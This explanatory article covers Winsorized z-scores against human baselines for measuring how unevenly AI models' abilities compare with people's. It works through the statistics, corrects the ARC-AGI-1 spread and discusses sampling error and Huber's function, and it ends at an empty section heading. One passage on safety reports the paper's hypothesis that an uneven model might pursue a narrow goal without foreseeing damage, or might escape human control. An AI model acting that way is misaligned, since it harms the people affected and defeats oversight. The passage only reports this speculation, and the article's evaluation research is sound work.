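# Winsorized z-scores against a human baseline: measuring where AI models exceed and fall short of people

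## What the measure is for and where it came from

A Winsorized z-score against a human baseline measures how far an AI model's result on a task is above or below people's results, and caps that distance at a fixed limit. Morris, Altman and colleagues proposed it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, dated 27 January 2026, as the building block for a measure of "jaggedness", or how uneven a model's abilities are compared with people's. All nine authors work at Google DeepMind.

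AI models can do expert work on one task and fail at another that most people find easy. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), compares two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 of 42 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school mathematicians, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the top model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was right 50.6% of the time, while people were right about 90% of the time. Because the scores come from different models, they illustrate the state of the technology more than the profile of any one system.

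Individual failures of this kind often do not last. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles. In the figures that Morris and colleagues use, people average 64.2% on it and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41%. By November 2026, ARC Prize, which makes the puzzles, listed the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on its leaderboard, *Results*. ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series, consists of small games that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, running with OpenAI's own memory features, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

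Models are still uneven, though these particular gaps have closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models 544 elementary questions and compared the kinds of question that models and people get wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the hardest types for the models and among the easiest for people. Across 19 types of question, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders of difficulty. The percentages can't be compared directly, because the exam kept only questions that at least one model got wrong, and the human and model figures come from different, overlapping sets of questions. The order of the broad categories did hold up for five models on the full set of candidate questions.

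*AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, found a similar contrast in spread. The gap between best and worst ability averaged 9.44 points for groups of people and 45.27 for language models. Averaging over a group evens out its members' strengths and weaknesses, which may explain part of the difference.

None of these raw scores shows how uneven a model is. Thirty-five points out of 42 is 83%, about 32 percentage points above 50.6%. But most adults would score close to nothing on the olympiad and about 90% on the clocks, so a model with both scores would be much more uneven by human standards than the 32-point gap suggests. Tests also differ in their units, and some have no maximum score. To put results from different tests on one scale, an evaluator needs to know how people do on each.

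### The word "jagged"

The image comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that *Organization Science* published in March 2026. The paper reports a randomized field experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) summarises the results. On a product-innovation exercise, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case where the decisive clue was in interview notes, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also had the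 introduction to prompting.

The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, with no sign of which side each is on. The experiment measured what happens to people who use the tool, but did not quantify the shape of the frontier.

Other writers have since used "jagged" in other senses. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the economist Joshua Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans describes a local problem in which a small change in wording or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, so a high average hides pockets of error. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategic games, calculates "local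 jaggedness" from how far a model's strength in each game departs from a smooth trend across similar games, with no human baseline in the formula.

Morris and colleagues call a model jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. A model that shares the human pattern is smooth. Suppose people average 90% on one test and 10% on another, with a similar spread of scores on both. A model that also scores 90% and 10% is smooth, while a model that scores 50% on both is jagged, even though its raw scores are equal. A model that is worse than people at everything is still smooth if it is worse by the same amount on each test.

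They made this choice because many worries about safety and usability concern the differences between what people and models can do. A person who wins an olympiad medal can read a clock, and users make the same kind of inference about machines, where it fails. They also address the obvious objection that people are uneven too. Coey (2026) makes the same observation in *On Jaggedness* and adds that the worry with AI is that it may be jagged "in an alien way which our institutions are not built to handle". Morris and colleagues deal with individual unevenness by comparing the model with the combined results of many people, never with one person.

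### Means, standard deviations and z-scores

The measure uses a few ideas from elementary statistics. In an invented example, five people take an arithmetic test with a maximum of 100 and score 45, 55, 60, 65 and 75. Their mean, the total divided by the number of people, is 60. The standard deviation describes how widely the scores spread around that mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The distances here are −15, −5, 0, 5 and 15, and their squares average 100, so the standard deviation is 10.

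The same five people take a clock-reading test, also out of 100. Their mean score is 90, with a standard deviation of 4. A model takes both tests and scores 80 on each.

A z-score is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the mean. The model's z-score is (80 − 60) / 10 = 2 on arithmetic and (80 − 90) / 4 = −2.5 on clocks. The same raw score of 80 is therefore a marked strength by human standards on arithmetic but a marked weakness on clocks. A task on which the model is far above people is called a spike, and a task on which it is far below them is called a valley.

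A score at the 99th percentile is higher than the scores of 99% of people. Z-scores can be converted to percentiles when human scores follow the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve in which most people score near the mean and very few score far from it. On that curve, a z-score of 0 is the 50th percentile, 1 is about the 84th, 2 is about the 98th and 2.3 is the 99th. When human scores do not follow the curve, as on a test that nearly everyone passes, a z-score can still be calculated, but converting it this way can give a badly wrong percentile.

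Medical researchers use z-scores for much the same purpose. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for analysing faces in rare-disease research, reports each facial measurement as a number of standard deviations from the mean of a control population, because a raw length or angle does not show whether a face is unusual.

The choice of reference group affects what z-scores can be used for. *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, calculates z-scores against the average of all the models tested, and cautions that such scores do not suit a leaderboard because they change whenever the set of models changes. A human baseline, the scores of a defined group of people on the task, does not change when a new model comes out.

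### The procedure in outline

Morris and colleagues' method has five steps.

1. Choose the tasks.
2. Choose the people whose scores will serve as the human baseline, such as a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts.
3. Standardise: turn the model's score on each task into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of those people on that task.
4. Clip: wherever a z-score lies above a chosen ceiling, replace it with the ceiling, and wherever it lies below the matching floor, replace it with the floor. The paper's example sets the ceiling at 3 and the floor at −3. "Winsorized" is a statistician's word for this treatment of extreme values.
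5. Summarise: list the clipped z-scores, one for each task, as a "jaggedness profile", and take their standard deviation as a single number, the "jaggedness index".

In the invented example, the profile is 2 and −2.5, and neither score needs clipping. If the model had scored 100 on arithmetic, its raw z-score of 4 would be clipped to 3.

The paper offers three frameworks for choosing tasks. The first uses cognitive abilities from psychology, such as reasoning and memory. The leading theories have ten to twenty broad categories, few enough to show a user at a glance, but a list of human faculties may miss skills that people lack, and a good score on a cognitive test may not carry over to real work. The second uses practical skills such as writing and coding. These mean more to users and match many existing benchmarks, but the catalogues range from 232 work activities in one American database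 to about 14,000 skills in a European one, and any shorter list involves some arbitrary selection. The third, deployed impacts, uses the tasks for which people and businesses already use AI. Policymakers may find it the most informative, but it lags behind events and shifts as the economic value of tasks changes.

The clipping in step 4 addresses two problems. First, a model can be so far above people on one task that this result dominates the rest. If its z-score is 40 on one task and between −2 and 2 on ten others, the spread of the scores comes almost entirely from the 40. Second, people cannot do some tasks at all. If every person scores zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and dividing by it gives an infinite or undefined z-score. Morris and colleagues want a measure that handles both cases and can still be read on a human scale. They concede that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary"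 and suggest tying it to a high human percentile.

### Intended uses, and use so far

The main hope for profiles is that they will help people tell models apart. Two models with similar averages can carry different risks if one is very persuasive but careless with facts, while the other is skilled at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safeguards. Users who have seen a model excel at one thing tend to trust it too much elsewhere, and a profile in the model's documentation might correct them. The paper also hypothesizes that jagged models will tend to complement workers, who keep an advantage where the models are weak, while smoother models may replace workers rather suddenly once they are cheap enough. Comparing the index across generations of models would show whether such a shift was under way.

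It is less clear what a high or low index means for safety, and the paper presents arguments in both directions. A model with exceptional scientific reasoning but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the damage. But the same weaknesses could stop it from carrying out a complicated plan without human help, arguably making it less likely to escape control than a model with more even abilities. Judging whether a falling index is good or bad therefore requires knowing which scores changed.

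The paper describes itself as a theoretical contribution and leaves measuring real models to later research. Its only real data are the scores of two Gemini models on two benchmarks, and the other three bars in its five-task sample profile are only illustrative. No published study that calculates the index over a broad set of tasks had been found by early December 2026.

Some later work comes close. *CogBattery* (2026) compares language models with people on tasks from psychology experiments, and divides the gap between each model and the human mean by the standard deviation across people. This is essentially the standardising step, but *CogBattery* uses the absolute size of the gap, so a model far above people and a model far below them can get the same value. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for tracking progress toward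 artificial general intelligence, cites the jaggedness paper, and Morris is a co-author. But it uses a different scale, the percentage of people that a system outperforms, and its profiles are hypothetical. Kelly and colleagues have the most recent evidence that models and people find different things hard. Two of them, Ryan Burnell and Samuel Albanie, also co-wrote the jaggedness paper, but their study neither cites it nor calculates the index.

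## Standardising a model's score against human performance

In symbols, the raw z-score that Morris and colleagues use is

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ is the mean of the human baseline and σ is the standard deviation (SD) of those people's scores. They work the formula through for two Gemini models on two tests. One is ARC-AGI-1, the set of visual puzzles. The other is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour contest for school students with 15 questions, each worth one point or nothing.

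| Test | Model | Model's score | Human mean | Human SD | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 1.99 |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 64.2% | 22.8% | −1.02 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 64.2% | 22.8% | 0.47 |

The arithmetic is correct. In the first row, for example, (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 is 1.99. Between the two models, the mathematics score rose by 1.05 points, or 0.30 human SDs, and the puzzle score rose by 34 percentage points, or 1.49 human SDs. By this measure, the improvement on the puzzles was about five times as large.

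Morris and colleagues then convert two of the z-scores to percentiles, assuming that human scores are normally distributed. They place Gemini 2.5 Pro in roughly the top 3% of human experts on the mathematics and the bottom 16% of people on the puzzles. The conversion is standard, though the rounding is a little loose, since the normal curve gives 2.3% and 15.4%. The human figures used in the conversion are less reliable, especially the 22.8%.

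### The wrong spread for ARC-AGI-1

Those puzzle figures come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a New York University study that recruited adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The data cover 946 people on the evaluation set, the 400 puzzles that make up the harder half of the public puzzles. The researchers assigned each person five puzzles at random and allowed three attempts at each, with no time limit. An average of 10.3 people tried each puzzle.

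For each puzzle, LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved it. The mean of those 400 shares is 64.2%, and their SD is 22.8 percentage points. This SD describes how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, whereas Morris and colleagues define σ as the SD of the human population, which is how much people differ from one another.

The SD across puzzles can be very different from the SD across people. If everyone solves one puzzle and nobody solves another, the SD across the two puzzles is 50 percentage points, but the SD across people is zero because every person scored 50%.

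A significance test in the study confirms what the 22.8 refers to. LeGris and colleagues compared the evaluation set with the 400 easier puzzles of the training set, where the mean was 76.2% and the SD 21.5 points. They used a t-test, which divides the difference between two means by the standard error of that difference, and reported t(798) = 7.67. The number in parentheses, the degrees of freedom, is the number of observations minus two. With 400 puzzles in each set it is 400 + 400 − 2 = 798, so the observations are puzzles. The value of t also comes out correctly, apart from rounding:

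12.0 / √((21.5² + 22.8²) / 400) = 7.66

If the SDs had described the 783 and 946 people in the study's two halves, t would have been about 11.2, with 1,727 degrees of freedom.

The spread across people was larger than 22.8 points, as two other results from the study show. Of the people given evaluation puzzles, 33.8% solved every one they tried and 16.7% solved none. Write scores as fractions and call the mean score across people m. The variance, which is the square of the SD, is the average squared distance from m. People with perfect scores contribute 0.338(1 − m)² to it, people with zero contribute 0.167m², and the remaining 49.5% cannot contribute less than nothing. So

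variance ≥ 0.338(1 − m)² + 0.167m²

The right-hand side is smallest when m is 0.669, where it equals 0.112. The SD across people was therefore at least the square root of 0.112, or 33.4 percentage points, whatever the mean.

Neither paper makes this calculation. In the worked example, using an SD of 33.4 instead of 22.8 changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score from −1.02 to −0.69 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.47 to 0.32. An even larger SD would bring both closer to zero. LeGris and colleagues have released every participant's submissions, so anyone can calculate the exact SD.

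The model can't be in the bottom 16% either, because by solving 41% of the puzzles it beat the 16.7% of participants who solved none and anyone who solved one or two out of five. The normal curve fits these scores poorly because half of the participants scored at the very top or bottom of the scale, where a normal curve would put very few. Converting the corrected z-score of −0.69 in the same way would give the 25th percentile, which is no more reliable.

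### Five puzzles per person

Part of the 33-point spread in scores comes from chance in which puzzles each person was given. Someone who could solve 64.2% of the whole set would have an 11% chance of solving all of five randomly chosen puzzles and a 0.6% chance of solving none. Their score would vary with an SD of √(0.642 × 0.358 / 5), or 21 points, from the choice of puzzles alone. That is far too little to explain why 33.8% of people had perfect scores and 16.7% scored zero, so people did differ in ability, though by less than their scores suggest.

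A model's benchmark score rests on far more than five puzzles. The fair comparison is with the spread that people would have shown if each had done the whole set. If V is the variance of their underlying success rates, then with five puzzles each

observed variance = V + (m(1 − m) − V) / 5

The second term is the average contribution of luck. With the minimum variance of 0.112 and a mean of 0.642, V is about 0.083, so the SD is 29 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would then be −0.81.

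That z-score is probably too far from zero, because the SD is at its minimum only if everyone in the middle group had the same score. If their scores had an SD of 20 points, which is plausible for people who solved between one and four puzzles out of five, the observed SD would be 36 points and the corrected SD would be 33, which would bring the z-score back to −0.7.

Dropouts complicate this further. Of the 946 people, 242 did not complete all their puzzles, and some of those who solved none may have given up early. The dropouts' scores rest on fewer than five puzzles, so luck affects them more. To estimate how much dropouts could have shifted the mean, LeGris and colleagues counted every missing puzzle first as a failure, which gave 55.9%, and then as a success, which gave 68.9%. They consider both extremes somewhat unrealistic.

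### Attempts and puzzle sets

The human mean also depends on the number of attempts allowed. People solved 47.8% of the evaluation puzzles within one attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. Morris and colleagues use the three-attempt figure, but the leaderboard results that LeGris and colleagues compared with human performance allowed models one or two attempts. If Gemini was allowed two attempts, the matching human mean is 60.2%.

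The table shows how much such choices change the z-scores. Every row uses an SD of 33.4 points, which is the minimum for three attempts and only a placeholder in the other rows.

| Human mean used | Gemini 2.5 Pro (41%) | Gemini 3 Pro (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, 64.2% | −0.69 | 0.32 |
| Two attempts, 60.2% | −0.57 | 0.44 |
| One attempt, 47.8% | −0.20 | 0.81 |
| Three attempts, missing puzzles all failed, 55.9% | −0.45 | 0.57 |
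| Three attempts, missing puzzles all solved, 68.9% | −0.84 | 0.18 |

In every row, Gemini 2.5 Pro is below the average online worker and Gemini 3 Pro is above. The size of the gap is much less certain, and in the first column it varies by a factor of four.

People and models may also have faced different puzzles. LeGris and colleagues tested people on the public evaluation set, whereas ARC Prize verifies leaderboard entries on a semi-private set. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives results for the same systems on both sets, and the difference varies by system. A 2020 competition winner, icecuber, scored 39% on the public set and 17% on the semi-private one. Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, and Ryan Greenblatt's entry scored 42% and 43%.

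Some of these drops could come from tuning systems to the public puzzles, which would not affect the human mean. But ARC Prize has also said, based on what it calls anecdotal evidence, that the sets may differ in difficulty for people, and that this makes comparing scores across them "tricky". If the semi-private puzzles are harder for people too, the human mean of 64.2% is too high for the Gemini scores, and both models' z-scores should be higher.

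### The mathematics baseline

The AIME figures are more reliable. The contest had two versions in 2025, and each student's score came from one of them. The mean of 6.24 is for the second version, AIME II, while the mean for AIME I was 6.16. Using 6.16 would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score from 1.99 to 2.01, a difference too small to need correcting.

The choice of version would matter in other years, such as 2010. *2010 AIME I* (2010), from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, reports an average of 4.12, from counts that add up to 3,618 students. MAA's *2010 Composite AIME / AMC Matrix for All Participants* (2010) reports an average of 4.92 for 6,528 students across both versions, which implies a mean of about 5.91 on AIME II. Using each version's own SD, a score of 13.2 would have had a z-score of 2.92 against the students who took AIME I and 2.37 against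 those who took AIME II.

Morris and colleagues do not say where the SD of 3.5 comes from, but it is plausible given the 2010 counts of students at each score from 0 to 15, which have an SD of 3.22. With an SD of 3.22, the two Gemini models' z-scores would be 2.16 and 2.49 instead of 1.99 and 2.29. The 2025 SD may differ from the 2010 one, since the contest was easier on average in 2025.

The "top 3%" ranking is harder to check. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on newly released mathematics contests, puts the top 1% of AIME participants at 84.4%, or 12.7 points out of 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.2 points place it in the top 1% whether 84.4% is that group's minimum score or its average, so "top 3%" ranks the model too low.

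The 2010 results depart from the normal curve in the other direction. A z-score of 1.99 that year corresponded to 11.3 points. The normal curve would put 2.3% of students above that level, but 3.2% scored 12 or more. Counting the students who scored below the model is more reliable than either conversion, and it takes no more work if the contest publishes its score distribution.

Students see the problems for the first time in the exam room, but a later model may have trained on them, because they become public after the exam. Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of this for the 2024 AIME. They therefore test models close to the date of each contest and flag results from models released after it.

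### Which people

The two tests in the worked example have different human baselines. Students qualify for the AIME mostly by doing well on an earlier contest, with roughly the top 13–15% invited from one version and the top 6–8% from another. Morris and colleagues treat these students as experts. The people who solved the ARC puzzles were adults aged 18 to 77 with no special training. The same profile therefore combines a score relative to talented mathematics students with a score relative to ordinary online workers.

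The choice of human baseline can greatly change a model's z-score. To illustrate with invented human scores, suppose a representative sample of adults took the AIME and averaged 1 point, with an SD of 1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13.2 would then have a z-score of 8.1. The same answers would have a z-score of 0.8 against a group of olympiad finalists who averaged 12 with the same SD.

Experts usually differ from the public in spread as well as in mean. When a group's scores vary little, σ is small, so the same gap in points gives a z-score further from zero. If the finalists' σ were 0.5, a model that scored 11 would be one point below their mean but have a z-score of −2.

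Using the same kind of comparison group for both tests would probably have made Gemini 2.5 Pro look more uneven. Its mathematics score would have been further above the mean for ordinary adults, and its puzzle score would probably have been further below the mean for a group as selective as the AIME's. Morris and colleagues see a use for both kinds of baseline. Data on average adults may be easier to get, while experts are the more useful comparison for skills with safety or economic consequences, such as coding in cybersecurity. Their formula works with either, but a reader needs to know which group was used for each bar of the profile.

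A LessWrong post, *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, explains that the 98% the ARC leaderboard lists for a "Human Panel" on ARC-AGI-1 was the score of one person, who attempted all 100 private puzzles. Against that baseline, even Gemini 3 Pro's 75% would count as a shortfall. A z-score would also need a standard deviation from another source, since one person's score can't provide it. For ARC-AGI-2, the next test in the series, the post argues that the listed human score of 100% should be about 53%. It adds that participants were given 90 minutes rather than a fixed number of puzzles to attempt, which rewarded them for skipping hard ones.

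LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as what an online worker will typically do at the given rate of pay. They expect that the averages would change with different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that many human baselines consist of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers, so a claim that a model has reached "human level" depends on who was recruited. They propose using the world's population as the reference group. Since nobody can test a random sample of humanity on every benchmark, they give a language model a question, the share of a known group that answered it correctly and a description of that group. The language model then estimates the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, allowing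 for differences in age, schooling, health and language.

The method predicted a full sample's results from a subgroup's with low error when used with the best version of the prompt. Extrapolating from the results of a school test to those of all humanity is a much larger step, and there are no real results to check it against. A world baseline would at least compare every bar of a profile with the same population, but it would not suit someone who wants to know whether a model can replace a specialist.

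### Sampling error

Even with the right group, an evaluator tests only some of its members, so the mean and standard deviation are both estimates. The resulting error in z can be calculated with standard statistics if the n people tested are a random sample from a population whose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

1. The sample mean has a standard error of σ/√n. An error of one σ in the mean moves z by 1, so this part contributes a variance of 1/n.
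2. The sample SD has a standard error of about σ/√(2n). If it is too large by some small percentage, z is too close to zero by about the same percentage, so this part contributes a variance of z²/(2n).
3. For normal data the two errors are independent, so their variances add.

The standard error of z is therefore

SE(z) ≈ √(1/n + z²/(2n))

For a z-score of 3 and a baseline of 30 people, the standard error is √(0.033 + 0.150), or 0.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2 to 3.8. Most of the error comes from the second term, because an error in the SD has a larger effect on scores further from the mean. A small baseline therefore gives the least precise estimates for the extreme scores that make a model look most uneven.

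| People in the baseline | SE at z = 0 | SE at z = 1 | SE at z = 2 | SE at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 550 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The error is negligible for the AIME, which has thousands of participants, and is a few hundredths for the ARC puzzles. The problems in the worked example come from the choice of numbers, so a larger sample would not have removed them.

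Many baselines are much smaller. *AwarenessBench* used three groups of 12 people: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. With 12 people, a z-score of 3 has a standard error of 0.68 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 4.3. The gap between two models is more certain, because an error in the human mean shifts both z-scores equally. If the models are one human SD apart, sampling error in the baseline gives that gap a standard error of about 0.2. Small samples also push z-scores away from zero on average, because underestimating the SD changes a z-score more than overestimating it by the same amount. If human scores are normally distributed, this inflation is about 7% with 12 people and 3% with 30.

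The n in the formula is the number of people whose scores produced the mean and SD, and it can be hard to determine. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that interpret sound, recruited 24 people and gave each of them 100 of its 640 questions. Each question had between two and five answers, which were averaged to give its human score. An SD taken across questions would repeat the mistake in the ARC example. An SD taken across the 24 people would be the right kind of figure, but it would partly reflect which questions each person happened to get.

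*PICon* (2026), which interrogates AI-simulated personas to test whether they stay consistent, recruited its human participants in waves. It tracked the human means and SDs as the sample grew from 20 people to 63, and stopped recruiting when the figures had settled. This is a sensible check on random error, but it cannot detect a sample that is skewed from the start. Participants recruited one another and were mostly Korean, which the paper lists as a limitation.

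The model's own score adds some error to the z-score. Balunovic and colleagues have each model answer every question four times and treat each answer as a separate trial. On the 30 problems of the two 2025 AIME papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 87.5% of 120 answers right, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. This error equals 0.45 points on a 15-point paper, or 0.13 in z. A single run through one 15-question paper would have a standard error of about 0.37 in z, larger than the 0.30 gap between the two Gemini models on mathematics.

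### How good published baselines are

Most benchmarks would not supply the numbers the formula needs. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues of human baselines in AI evaluation. The review found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different questions, and no reporting of uncertainty.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two of them (51.5%) had no human baseline. Another 27.7% gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on, so readers could begin to estimate sampling error for only about a fifth of the papers. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that a missing description is not evidence of a bad test, so the underlying studies may still have been careful.

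They then measured how much such details matter. In their main experiment, people answered 960 questions from ten benchmarks under four conditions. They saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and saw the question either only after the image or both before and after it. Their average accuracy ranged from 66.9% with a brief glimpse and no question in advance to 81.0% with unlimited viewing and the question first. On one benchmark the gap was 24.4 percentage points. Thirteen of the 20 models tested beat people who had only the brief glimpse, and six beat people who had unlimited time and saw the question first.

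Such differences directly change the z-score. If the human SD on a test is 12 points, a change of 24 points in the human mean moves every model's z-score by 2, enough to turn a clear spike into an average result. The answer format has a similar effect. Kang and colleagues cut questions down to two options, and when they restored the full list, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points and the models' accuracy fell by 18 to 26 points. A comparison that used one format for people and the other for models would therefore be badly wrong.

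For everyday use, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and then letting them look at the picture for as long as they want, because this is closest to how models take the test. They do not consider the result a limit on human ability. People failed some questions about details in large pictures that models answered correctly, perhaps because the details were too small to make out on a fixed screen.

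People and models should also have access to the same tools. Morris and colleagues define their baseline as people working unaided, though they acknowledge that in practice both people and models will often have calculators, search engines and other software. *AwarenessBench* allowed its participants pen and paper, calculators and translation dictionaries, but no search engines or chatbots.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, would make many of these details public. Under the standard, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's, or explain why there is no human baseline. The standard accepts the mean as a summary of human performance, but calculating a z-score also requires the SD across people. Publishing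 each person's score, or a table of counts like the MAA's, would let other researchers calculate the SD.

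## Clipping scores at a fixed ceiling and floor

Morris and colleagues put every raw z-score through the formula

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

where z′ is the clipped z-score and C is the ceiling. The inner part, min(C, z), takes the smaller of the two numbers, so no result is above C. The outer part takes the larger of that result and −C, so no result is below −C. Five invented z-scores show the effect when C is 3.

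| Raw z-score | After min(3, z) | Clipped z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| −7 | −7 | −3 |

Clipping leaves scores between −3 and 3 unchanged. It never changes a score's sign, so a model above the human mean on a task stays above it. It can create ties, since 12 and 3.4 both become 3, but it never places a lower raw score above a higher one.

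Clipping removes all differences between scores beyond the same limit. The gap of 8.6 between the top two scores falls to zero, and the gap between 3.4 and 1 shrinks from 2.4 to 2. A clipped score of 3 could come from any raw score of 3 or higher, so readers cannot recover the raw score from it.

### Winsorizing and trimming

In *The Future of Data Analysis* (1962), the statistician John Tukey named Winsorizing after Charles Winsor. When Winsor found a suspicious extreme value in a sample, he replaced it with the nearest value he did not seriously doubt. Trimming, the simpler alternative, removes equal numbers of the highest and lowest values.

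Classical Winsorizing takes its limits from the data, whereas in the jaggedness measure the evaluator fixes them in advance. The next table shows each treatment applied to the same five scores, with Winsorizing and trimming acting on one value at each end.

| | Raw | Clipped at ±3 | Classically Winsorized | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 12 | 3 | 3.4 | removed |
| | 3.4 | 3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
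| | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lowest | −7 | −3 | −0.5 | removed |
| Mean | 1.78 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 1.30 |

Fixed limits are better for comparing models because each clipped score depends only on the model's result on that task and on the human baseline. Under classical Winsorizing, if the model improved from 3.4 to 9 on its second-best task, its score on the best task would also rise from 3.4 to 9, even though its result there had not changed. Classical Winsorizing would also alter the highest and lowest scores in a profile whose scores all lay between −1 and 1 and needed no correction. Trimming would delete the model's best and worst tasks, which readers of a jaggedness profile most want to see.

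Other statisticians also use "winsorize" in the looser sense. The documentation for robustbase, an R package, describes an algorithm that "winsorizes at k standard deviations" (robustbase's *Safe (generalized) Huber M-Estimator of Location*). By default, that algorithm estimates the centre and spread from the data it winsorizes, whereas the jaggedness measure takes both from people's scores.

Tukey instead wanted a good estimate of the centre of a sample that contained "wild shots", readings thrown off by some occasional cause. A colleague with long experience of engineering data estimated that about 10% of readings were wild shots. If their standard deviation is three times that of the other readings, they contribute as much variance as the remaining 90%, since 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 × 1².

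He also gave figures for how much precision is lost or gained by guarding against outliers. For samples of 11 values from a normal distribution, the variance of the ordinary mean is 0.091. Winsorizing two values at each end raises it by about 4%, to 0.095, and trimming them raises it by about 12%, to 0.102. For samples from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with extremely long tails, the variance of the ordinary mean is infinite, while the variances of the Winsorized and trimmed means are finite.

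This argument applies only partly to AI models. A very high z-score usually reflects a real ability rather than a faulty reading, and a measure of unevenness is meant largely to capture extreme results. Clipping them needs another justification, such as keeping the scale readable.

The argument does apply to errors in the human baseline. Suppose a model's true z-score is 5 and the evaluator has tested only 12 people. The earlier formula for sampling error gives a standard error of √(1/12 + 25/24), or 1.06, so the raw z-score could easily fall anywhere between 2.9 and 7.1. Nearly every value in that range clips to 3. The clipped score is therefore much more stable than the raw one, but it shows only that the model is far above people.

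### Huber's function

The clipping formula also appears in robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when some of the data are bad. Statisticians call it Huber's psi function, after Peter Huber, who developed it in the 1960s as part of a method for estimating the centre of a sample.

1. Choose the centre T that makes the sum of ρ(x − T) over all the values x as small as possible, where ρ is a penalty for being far from T. If the penalty is ρ(t) = t²/2, T is the ordinary mean.
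2. Huber's penalty is t²/2 for distances up to a cutoff k, and k|t| − k²/2 beyond it. Past the cutoff, the penalty grows in proportion to the distance instead of its square, so one remote value has less pull.
3. At the minimum, the slope of the total penalty is zero. The slope of ρ, written ψ, equals t between −k and k, stays at k above that range and stays at −k below it.

So ψ(t) = max(−k, min(k, t)), which is the clipping formula with k in place of C.

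Huber clips distances from the centre he is estimating, while Morris and colleagues clip distances from the human mean, so the two methods give different averages. For the five scores above and a cutoff of 3, Huber's estimate is 1.3, because the distances from 1.3 are 10.7, 2.1, −0.3, −1.8 and −8.3, which clip to 3, 2.1, −0.3, −1.8 and −3 and add up to zero. The mean of the clipped z-scores is 0.7.

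Huber proved that his penalty is the safest choice in a particular situation, where most values come from a normal distribution but a known share ε come from some unknown symmetric one. In large samples it gives the smallest worst-case variance. The cutoff follows from ε through the equation

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k and Φ(−k) is the share of the curve below −k. The default cutoff in robustbase, 1.5, is the best choice when about 4% of the values are contaminated. A cutoff of 3 would be best when about one value in 4,000 is. A list of a model's abilities has no such share of contaminated values, so the theory cannot supply C, and an evaluator has to choose it on other grounds.

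### How far one task can move the mean

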